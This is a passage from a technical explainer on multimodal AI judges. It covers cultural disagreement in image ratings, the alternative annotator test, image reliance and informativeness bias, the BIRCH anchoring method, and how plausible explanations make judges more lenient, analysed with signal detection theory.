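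$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r_{AB}}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.12}{2}} = 0.66$$

A judge reaches this by averaging the two groups' standardised scores. It would then agree with each group less well than a member of that group does.

The −0.12 correlation doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree about images in general, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose many questions that would divide the groups. The two groups' averages were both high or both low for 266 images, and the other 360 were contested. The correlation also combines images of very different kinds. Within each kind, it was positive, between 0.04 and 0.39, so the negative overall figure must come from differences between the kinds. On the other hand, all ten annotators knew both cultures well, which probably made their answers more alike than those of people who know only one.

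Six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from American companies and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 from Chinese ones, rated the same images. The table gives the average distance between their scores and each group's ratings, so a lower number means closer agreement.

| Images | Distance from American ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American scenes | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese scenes | 1.83 | 0.94 |

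For each half of the images, the judges' ratings were closer to those of annotators from the culture shown, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese scenes. One reason is the tendency to give high scores that Chen and colleagues found in 2024. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even for the 213 images that the American annotators rated 2 or lower on average, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 at most 24% of the time. A judge that rarely scores below 3 will appear to agree with whichever group rates more generously, which for the Chinese scenes was usually the Chinese annotators.

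The habit doesn't explain everything. When Lee and colleagues told the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person, the scores usually moved in the expected direction, but not far enough. Even the best combination of model and instructions differed from the American ratings by 1.26 points on Chinese scenes, compared with 0.59 on American scenes. Showing the judges five example ratings from one of the groups didn't solve the problem either. The judges from Chinese companies leaned slightly further towards the Chinese ratings, but the image being rated mattered far more than the company that made the model.

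A single agreement figure from a mixed pool of graders would hide all of this. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a grader

An AI judge's correlation with human graders can be well below 1 and still be as high as a person could achieve. The alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues accounts for this by checking whether the judge represents a group of graders at least as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three human graders and between 50 and 100 answers that all of them have graded.

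The test leaves out one grader at a time. For each answer, it records whether the judge's score or the excluded grader's score is closer to the remaining graders' scores. Suppose three people give an image the scores 4, 4 and 2, and the judge gives it a 4. When the test leaves out the third person, the judge is closer to the other two, so it wins. When the test leaves out either of the others, the judge and the excluded grader tie because both gave a 4.

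Repeating this for every answer gives, for each grader, the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well. Calderon and colleagues propose comparing judges by the average of these shares, which they call the average advantage probability. They also use a statistical test to compare the judge with each grader, allowing the judge to do slightly worse because it is cheaper and faster than a person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the graders.

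The test compares the judge with another human, so it is easier to pass when the graders disagree. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 might pass on a question of taste but fail on a question of fact. Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, two of which combined images and text. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. So a judge can sometimes replace a human grader, but a developer would still have to test the particular model and prompt.

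The result also depends on who the graders are. Suppose four Americans rate a scene 2 and one Chinese grader rates it 4. A judge that gives it a 2 ties with each American and beats the Chinese grader, while a judge that gives it a 4 loses to all four Americans. With four Chinese graders and one American, the results would reverse. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that accounts for minority opinions.

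## Removing the picture: judges that prefer the more informative answer

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that multimodal judges often favor answers that seem good but don't match the picture. When people preferred the more informative of two answers about an image, GPT-4o agreed with them 85% of the time. When they preferred the less informative one, it agreed 26% of the time. Removing the image lowered its overall accuracy by just one percentage point. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images, but they have much stronger evidence that judges prefer informative answers.

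### Accuracy with and without the image

The image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{with image}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without image}}$$

Zou and colleagues calculated it on 7,756 pairs of answers from Chen and colleagues' benchmark and on 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench, which keeps only pairs that several smaller models misjudged. The table gives percentages for six judges from 2023 to 2025.

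| Judge | Score, Chen and colleagues' pairs | Score, VL-RewardBench | Chen and colleagues' pairs: with image | Without | VL-RewardBench: with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 | 66.45 | 65.46 | 61.12 | 57.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 | 66.92 | 64.94 | 56.25 | 53.71 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 2.82 | 4.02 | 65.28 | 62.46 | 59.46 | 55.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.89 | 2.13 | 56.21 | 53.32 | 44.76 | 42.63 |
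| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 2.52 | 58.95 | 59.96 | 48.83 | 46.31 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.13 | 1.88 | 65.35 | 65.48 | 56.01 | 54.13 |

The image added less than 3 points on the first set and less than 5 on the second. Guessing would score 50%. The two older LLaVA models probably score below that on VL-RewardBench because smaller versions of them helped select its difficult pairs.

GPT-4o's 66% is also well below the 77% that Chen and colleagues reported for the older GPT-4V with ties left out. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o is a worse judge, because GPT-4V could declare a tie on difficult pairs, while Zou and colleagues' published judging prompt requires a choice between A and B. Zou and colleagues also changed some of the human labels.

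### What a small gain in accuracy can hide

An image can turn a wrong verdict into a right one, but it can also do the opposite. Let $g$ be the share of pairs on which adding the image corrects the judge's verdict, and $h$ the share on which it spoils a correct one. Then

$$\text{IRS} = g - h \qquad\qquad \text{share of verdicts changed} = g + h$$

Suppose that adding the image to 100 pairs corrects 11 verdicts and makes 10 correct verdicts wrong. The image reliance score is only 1 point, even though the image changed 21 verdicts. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 therefore means that the image helped slightly more often than it hurt, but it does not measure how often the image changed the verdict.

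The score is also imprecise when the image changes many verdicts. If the image changed a fifth of GPT-4o's verdicts, the 95% interval around the score of 0.99 would run from about 0 to 2 points, assuming the pairs are independent. On the smaller VL-RewardBench, the margin would be about 2.5 points in either direction.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, criticise the image reliance score for comparing two overall accuracies instead of tracking individual verdicts. They also argue that it doesn't separate a judge's reaction to a missing image from its reaction to what the image shows. In their experiment, judges assessed written reasoning about charts and other images. Four closed models, including GPT-4o, changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was the wrong image. For four open models, the figures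 were 24% and 41%. Closed models may therefore change their verdicts on a blank image partly because they have no image at all. These percentages don't carry over to Zou and colleagues' pairs, because the task was different.

Text can also predict which answer people will prefer. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that in curated pairs, the answer that matches the image is usually also the more fluent one. Looking at the image could then confirm what the text already suggested without making the judge more accurate.

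Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how well reward models can identify preferred answers from text alone. Reward models give answers numerical scores that developers can use to train other models. The researchers trained theirs on three datasets of preferred and rejected answers about images. With images, the models picked the preferred answer in 87.1%, 100% and 87.0% of new pairs from the same datasets. Models trained and tested without images picked it in 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5%.

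Length explained only part of this. The text-only models remained highly accurate even when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the preferred answer was the longer one half the time. In one dataset, the rejected answers were correct answers with false details added, and these often had little to do with the question. A model could learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it was true. That is roughly the opposite of preferring the more informative answer, so the textual cues that predict human choices differ between datasets.

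Reliance on these cues made the models less accurate when they were tested on another dataset. Li and colleagues divided each new test set into pairs that a text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. Models that could see the images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Such a large gap suggests that they used many of the same cues as the text-only model, despite having the images.

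Textual cues can't fully explain the low scores that Zou and colleagues found, though. GPT-4o was wrong on about a third of the pairs even with the image, so there was plenty of room for the image to help. Some of those pairs may have depended on style or had a mistaken human label. On the rest, GPT-4o may have ignored the image, misread it, or read it correctly but given it too little weight. The score doesn't show which of these happened.

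*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) made a similar criticism of the same formula before anyone applied it to judges. Suppose a model has to say whether a caption about a cat matches a picture of a dog. It looks at the picture and correctly says no, but it also says no without the picture, because it has nothing that matches the caption. Its accuracy is the same both times, so the score is zero even though it used the picture.

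They propose measuring how much each part of the input affects the output, whether or not the output is correct. Their method hides many different combinations of words and image patches and calculates each part's average effect, known as its Shapley value. If $\Phi_I$ is the sum of the absolute values for the image patches and $\Phi_T$ the sum for the words, the image's share is

$$\frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_I + \Phi_T}$$

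A high share would show that the image influenced the verdict, but not that the judge understood the image. Parcalabescu and Frank tested six earlier vision-language models, none of them judges.

The image does help newer judges when the task is to check whether a single answer is correct. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges under four conditions that differed in the explanation given with the answer. Blank images made the judges worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. The right answers in that experiment depended on the image, whereas preferences between two answers also depend on qualities such as helpfulness and detail. A judge may therefore use images more than its image reliance score on preference data suggests.

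### Informative but wrong

One question in Zou and colleagues' data asks for the name of a park in a photograph. Answer A says the name isn't visible. Answer B gives a name and falsely says it is inscribed on a bench. The human graders preferred A, but the judge chose B. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it correctly said that no sign in the picture gave the park's name.

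They call an answer informative if it adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. Answer B is more informative in this sense because it gives a name, even though the name is made up.

To find out how common this problem was, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then divided the pairs according to whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer. Informativeness bias is the difference between a judge's accuracy on these two groups:

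$$\text{IB} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{more informative preferred}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{less informative preferred}}$$

A judge that does equally well on both groups has a bias of zero. These are the results on the pairs from Chen and colleagues:

| Judge | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
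| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

All five judges did worse than guessing when people preferred the less informative answer. Random mistakes would only bring a judge's accuracy down towards 50%, so something must have been steering these judges towards the wrong answer.

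GPT-4o's overall accuracy looks decent because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs:

$$0.68 \times 85.3\% + 0.32 \times 26.3\% = 66.4\%$$

If each kind of pair made up half of the data, its accuracy would be only 55.8%. More generally, if people prefer the less informative answer in a share $q$ of the pairs, GPT-4o's expected accuracy in percent is

$$85.3 - 59.0\,q$$

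It would do worse than guessing once $q$ passed about 0.6. Zou and colleagues say the even mix better reflects judges' real performance, but the right mix depends on what a developer is comparing. Two models that differ mainly in how much they explain will produce a different mix from two that differ mainly in how often they invent details.

A rule that always picked the more informative answer would be right on 68% of the pairs without using the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight judges in the study, scored 67.6% with the image. GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in about 82% of pairs, so it favored informative answers more strongly than the human graders did.

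The image helped restrain this preference. Informativeness bias was up to 18.6 points higher when the judges had no image. The image reliance score was also consistently higher on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Both results suggest that the judges used the image, and used it more when it mattered, but they still didn't use it nearly enough.

Zou and colleagues argue that the judges often choose the wrong answer to questions they can answer correctly themselves. The park question supports this, but the paper gives only selected examples. It doesn't report how often a judge that chose wrongly could answer the question correctly by itself.

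In one of the examples, GPT-4o may have adopted a false claim from an answer it was grading, not just valued detail over accuracy. The question is what is written at the top of the left page of a book. The preferred answer gives only the title. The other describes both pages at length, but mistakes a photograph's caption for the text at the top and places the title on the right page. GPT-4o read the title correctly when answering by itself, but as a judge it said that the title was on the right page, as the wrong answer did.

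The study has no text-only questions, and judges of text can also favour longer answers, so the results don't show that informativeness bias is stronger with images. They do suggest how the bias could do more harm with images, since a false detail about an image can be impossible to spot from the text alone.

### Who labelled the pairs

The bias figures depend on GPT-4o's labels of which answer was more informative. To check those labels, Zou and colleagues had people label 100 pairs from each benchmark using the same criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 91% of the pairs from Chen and colleagues' benchmark and 94% of those from VL-RewardBench, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88.

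That is good agreement, but it is less clear what the label measures. GPT-4o's instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and to count conciseness as part of informativeness. This comes close to asking which answer looks better without the image. When GPT-4o is also the judge, its informativeness bias may partly measure how often its verdict with the image matches its opinion of the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of 60.2 on the same data, slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

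Errors in the human labels can also make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose the more informative answer is better in 75 of 100 pairs, and the human labels are wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is better. The labels then favour the more informative answer in 70 pairs (67.5 correctly and 2.5 by mistake) and the less informative one in 30 (22.5 correctly and 7.5 by mistake). A judge that always chooses the better answer agrees with 96% of the labels that favour the more informative answer but only 75% of those that favour the less informative one, which gives it an informativeness bias of 21 points.

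Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them before running their tests. For one photograph of a street with too many flags to count easily, the graders had preferred an answer that said there were 27. The researchers changed the label to mark the answer that said there were too many to count as the better one.

Other corrections were more debatable. One question asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag, and both answers say left. Which answer is better depends on how much weight the explanation deserves. Zou and colleagues don't say how many labels they changed or whether anyone checked the changes independently. This matters because their view of what makes an answer better could have influenced both the labels and the size of the bias.

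However, label errors can't account for GPT-4o's score of 26.3%. For a perfect judge to score that low, almost three quarters of the labels that favoured the less informative answer would have to be wrong. GPT-4o is therefore biased towards the more informative answer, though the size of the bias is uncertain.

### Informativeness and length

More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges could simply be choosing the longer answer. Zou and colleagues measured length bias the same way as informativeness bias, by comparing accuracy when people preferred the longer answer with accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. On the pairs from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o had a length bias of 32.9 points and an informativeness bias of 59.0. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 9.9 and 40.6.

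Zou and colleagues then made the answers nearly equal in length. They had GPT-4o extend the shorter answer by repeating its content or making it wordier, under strict instructions not to add information. They kept only the pairs whose lengths were then within five words of each other. The table shows informativeness bias before and after this change.

| Judge | Chen and colleagues' pairs: before | After | VL-RewardBench: before | After |
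|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Between 61% and 83% of the bias remained, so length is only part of the explanation. But the padding may have inflated the remaining bias, because repetition makes an answer worse and the human preference applied to the original, unpadded answer. If people preferred a short, accurate answer and the judge rejected a padded version of it, the judge may have been reacting to the padding.

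Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. Their experiment can't establish that, because it equalises length and lets informativeness vary. Testing the claim would also require pairs that are equally informative but differ in length.

Some newer open judges still prefer longer responses. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of assistance for visually impaired people, includes pairs designed to test for length bias. MiniCPM-V4.5-8B preferred the longer response in 80.3% of these pairs and InternVL3.5-8B in 66.7%. Youtu-VL-4B preferred it in 52.5%, close to an even split.

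### BIRCH: comparing answers with a corrected version

To reduce informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues developed BIRCH, short for "Balanced Informativeness and CoRrectness with a Truthful AnCHor". The judge first writes a corrected text, the anchor, and then compares the candidate answers with it. No extra training is necessary. The procedure has three steps:

1. The judge checks each candidate answer against the image. It corrects errors, removes claims that the image doesn't support and notes why it removed them. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 but the picture doesn't show the exact model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that it can't confirm the model.
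2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into one anchor, leaving out repetition and keeping the more accurate and detailed version of each point.
3. The judge receives the question, the image, both original answers and the anchor, and chooses the better answer.

The anchor covers the same details as the candidates, so the judge can check a claim about the aircraft's model or a park's name by comparing two texts.

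Zou and colleagues also tested two simpler aids. In one, the judge captioned the image before comparing the answers. In the other, it answered the question itself and used that answer as a reference. The table gives accuracy on the pairs from Chen and colleagues.

| Judge | No aid | Caption | Own reference answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
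| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 66.9% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

BIRCH improved the accuracy of all eight judges, by 2.6 to 9.8 points on this data and by 2.6 to 5.8 points on VL-RewardBench. The captions and self-written references also gave the judge an extra text, but their effects were small and inconsistent. BIRCH's improvement must therefore come from more than having an extra text.

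A caption often omits the detail in dispute. In the park example, the caption didn't mention whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one. A self-written reference can cause the opposite problem. Asked what make of car was in a picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only that it was a Volkswagen. It then rejected the preferred answer for speculating that the car was electric or hybrid, although the picture showed it plugged into a charging cable.

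GPT-4o's results by type of pair show how the two kinds of reference differ:

| Aid | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Own reference answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

When GPT-4o was given its own answer as a reference, it gained 5.5 points on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer but lost 4.6 on the other pairs, which are more common. If GPT-4o could usually produce the right answer but failed to use it while judging, we'd expect the reference to help more. Solving the problem first helped GPT-4 much more in the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues, but a maths problem usually has one answer, while a picture description can contain many true details that the reference leaves out.

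BIRCH improved both figures. GPT-4o became much better at recognising when the more informative answer was wrong, but it still chose the more informative answer in about 79% of pairs, down from 82%.

How well BIRCH works depends on the quality of the anchor. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the correctness of the original answers and of anchors written by two judges. The two sets of original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21, while the anchors averaged 4.38 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.74 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. This is consistent with the smaller improvement for LLaVA, the weaker model. But GPT-5 is also an AI judge, and it too may have favoured the anchors because they were more detailed.

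It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the image, because Zou and colleagues report no test of BIRCH with the image removed. Such a test would show whether merging and tidying the answers helps by itself.

BIRCH needs one extra call to the model, because a single prompt covers both the corrections and the merging. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one graphics processor, the time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. That may be acceptable for a benchmark of a few thousand pairs, but it would add a lot of computing time for a judge that grades millions of answers during training.

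Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right only 45.3% of the time when people preferred the less informative answer, slightly worse than guessing. Sometimes the anchor was wrong. In a chart of likes on TikTok, the correct figure for one user was 5,200 million. One answer gave that number, and the other gave 5.2 million with a longer explanation. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor.

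In other cases, the anchor was sound but the judge didn't follow it. One question asked what was inside an oval object that a boy was holding. The preferred answer, which said the object was a balloon filled with a light gas, matched the anchor. GPT-4o chose the other answer because it was "more detailed", even though it described the balloon's shape, string and shiny surface without saying what was inside.

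## Adding an explanation: judges that accept more wrong answers

In the pairs that Zou and colleagues studied, the more informative answer also made different claims, so their results can't show how extra text affects the verdict on a fixed answer. Cai and colleagues tested this with JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark that varies the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. On average, 14 multimodal judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a plain justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the justification mainly made them more lenient, with no clear loss in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

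### How JUPE works

JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. Cai and colleagues took them from six existing datasets and dropped every question that GPT-5.4 with extended thinking got wrong. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, then answered 180 of the questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. For the other 70, which are easy, it wrote wrong answers on purpose.

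GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the main explanations, each 80 to 100 words long. For a plain justification, it was given the image and the finished answer, and it explained why the answer was right. For step-by-step reasoning, it wrote the reasoning and the answer together. In one example, the question is which country in a chart has the second-lowest GDP per capita in the final year, and the candidate answer is Ethiopia. According to the plain justification, Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's is just above it, which sounds sensible but can't be confirmed without the chart.

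The judges had no reference answer. They chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections. They compared the verdicts with the datasets' answer keys, not with human grades. Four people checked a sample of 60 items, and a majority considered the key correct for 93% of the questions they found sound.

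### Effects on right and wrong answers

The table shows the percentage of answers that some of the judges rejected in the 180-question set.

| Judge | Wrong, no explanation | Wrong, plain | Wrong, step by step | Correct, no explanation | Correct, plain | Correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 63.5 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
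| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 42.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 23.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 |

Most of the average drop comes from the eight open models. With a plain justification, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 21 points, compared with 1.5 points for the six closed models. The average drop for the closed models is small partly because two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation. The rejection rates of the other four fell by 4 to 8 points.

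Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which made up for most of their extra mistakes on wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B became more accurate overall even though it accepted more wrong answers.

Judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same average effect as plain ones. Even on the 70 easy questions, they lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Inability to answer the question can't fully explain such errors, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all the easy questions correctly by itself and its rejection rate for wrong answers still fell by about six points.

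In the 180-question set, the right and wrong answers belong to different questions, which may differ in difficulty. A second set avoids this problem by giving each of 120 questions about everyday scenes one correct and one wrong answer. With a plain justification added, judges rejected 57.5% of the wrong answers, down from 73.0%, and 4.0% of the correct ones, down from 13.7%. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, judges rejected only 50.3% of the wrong answers, even though the box showed where the object was and not whether it was the right answer.

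The effect may be larger in ordinary use, where a judge often receives the explanation and the answer as one piece of text. Cai and colleagues tested both formats with six open judges and converted the verdicts to a 0-to-100 scale. A plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14 points when it was separate from the answer and by 23 when the two were merged.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

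Signal detection theory separately measures how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general. It assumes that the judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it seems and rejects any answer that scores below a threshold.

Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers. The decision criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative $c$ means the judge is lenient.

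If the impressions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the judge rejects these shares of wrong and correct answers:

$$R_{\text{wrong}} = \Phi\left(c + \frac{d'}{2}\right) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{correct}} = \Phi\left(c - \frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Writing $z$ for its inverse and solving the two equations gives

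$$d' = z(R_{\text{wrong}}) - z(R_{\text{correct}}) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(R_{\text{wrong}}) + z(R_{\text{correct}})\bigr]$$

Without an explanation, the average rejection rates of 42.4% and 23.3% correspond to $z$ values of −0.192 and −0.729. Their difference, $d'$, is 0.54, and their average, $c$, is −0.46. With a plain justification, the $z$ values are −0.533 and −1.146, so $d'$ is 0.61 and $c$ is −0.84.

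The table applies the same calculation to all the conditions, including two controls.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

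Adding an explanation hardly changed discriminability but moved the criterion a long way. Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture, meaning that a judge becomes more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when a plausible explanation accompanies it. The judges weren't good at the task to begin with. At a $d'$ of 0.54, even a judge with a neutral criterion would be right only 61% of the time.

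The evidence that the criterion changed is much stronger than the evidence that discriminability stayed the same. For the plain justification, Cai and colleagues calculated an average change in $c$ of −0.39 across the judges, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to −0.29. The interval for the change in $d'$ is −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide compared with a starting value of 0.54, so a moderate loss or gain in discriminability is still possible.

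A lower $c$ could mean that the judges lowered their standards, or that the explanation made every answer seem more correct by the same amount while the threshold stayed the same. Both would produce the same verdicts and rejection rates, so the data can't show which one happened.

### Empty and mismatched explanations

The controls test whether any text that looks like an explanation makes the judges more lenient. The empty explanation refers to "key visual elements" and "relevant factors" without mentioning anything specific to the question. It made the judges slightly stricter, so the leniency isn't explained by the mere presence of an explanation. However, the empty explanation ends by saying the conclusion holds "with moderate confidence", and this hedge could have made the judges more cautious.

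For the mismatched explanation, Cai and colleagues used the reasoning for another question in the same domain. The Ethiopia answer, for example, came with an argument that Tajikistan's share of a disease burden had risen by about 0.5. All 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the correct answers. Because such an explanation also argues for a different answer, the size of this shift doesn't measure the effect of removing support alone. Together, the controls suggest that the judges respond to whether the text supports the answer they are grading.

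### Blank images

The 11 judges in the earlier blank-image test were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones without the picture. Their $d'$, calculated from average rejection rates, fell from 0.46 to 0.14 when they had no explanation, from 0.48 to 0.21 with a plain justification and from 0.55 to 0.24 with step-by-step reasoning. The judges were therefore using the image even when they also had an explanation.

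A plain justification made these judges more lenient with or without the image. It lowered $c$ by about 0.48 when they had the real image and by 0.61 when the image was blank. This suggests that the image reduced the effect a little, but that much of it comes from the text.

Experiments on text alone also show that explanations can sway a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23% were correct. When the same model acted as judge, it accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it.

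Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, accepting 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it. But with the reasoning, it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without. The effect of an explanation thus depends on both the judge's ability and the explanation's quality.

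Neither study compares image and text questions under the same conditions, so we don't know whether images make plausibility capture worse.

### Two judges that didn't become more lenient

The criterion moved towards acceptance for every judge except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose by about 0.12 with either a plain justification or step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.11 with the empty explanation. The rise seems to have come from the presence of extra text and to have depended little on whether the text supported the answer.

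One possible reason is that Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed more reasoning. Cai and colleagues set every closed judge to the lowest reasoning level available, which was "low" for this model but "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "none" for the GPT models. GPT-5.4 had answered all the retained questions correctly with extended thinking, but only 59% at the setting used for judging. The results may therefore overstate the problem for judges that reason at length. Asking six open judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect, but these were weaker models.

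A plain justification made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising $d'$ by 0.50. The empty explanation raised $d'$ by 0.29, so the content of the explanations can't be the whole reason. Chance may also have contributed, since the increase in rejected wrong answers from 28.1% to 38.5% is a net change of only ten verdicts. On the questions about everyday scenes, Luna became more lenient with a plain justification, rejecting 70.8% of wrong answers, down from 75.0%.

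### Warnings and other instructions

Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the judging prompt. The table shows average results for ten judges on answers with step-by-step reasoning, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the rejection rates.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 9.8% | 0.59 | −1.00 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.8% | 13.7% | 0.59 | −0.80 |
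| Work out your own answer first | 26.8% | 11.2% | 0.60 | −0.92 |
| The explanation may bias you | 24.3% | 10.9% | 0.54 | −0.96 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 22.8% | 10.5% | 0.51 | −1.00 |

Without an explanation, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers and had a $c$ of −0.50. The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it reversed only about two fifths of the shift. It also made the judges stricter with correct answers, and $d'$ stayed the same. Its effect varied widely between judges. With the instruction, Gemma 3-12B rejected 50.0% of wrong answers, up from 27.1%, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected 11.5%, down from 12.5%.

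This was a weak test of solving the problem first, because the prompt still restricted the judges' output to the final verdict. With reasoning at its lowest setting, they had little or no space to work out an answer. Solving first helped much more in the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues, where GPT-4 wrote out a full solution before judging.

Two studies of text found that prompts can change leniency much more than accuracy or discriminability:

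- *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs, which were 96.5% accurate on average. The leniency rate was 81.3% with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one.
- In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the type of system prompt had a much larger effect on $c$ than on $d'$ across 13 models (partial η², a measure of effect size, was 0.29 for $c$ and 0.08 for $d'$).

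A stricter prompt can offset some of the leniency, but a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs better information or more ability.

### Agreement with human graders

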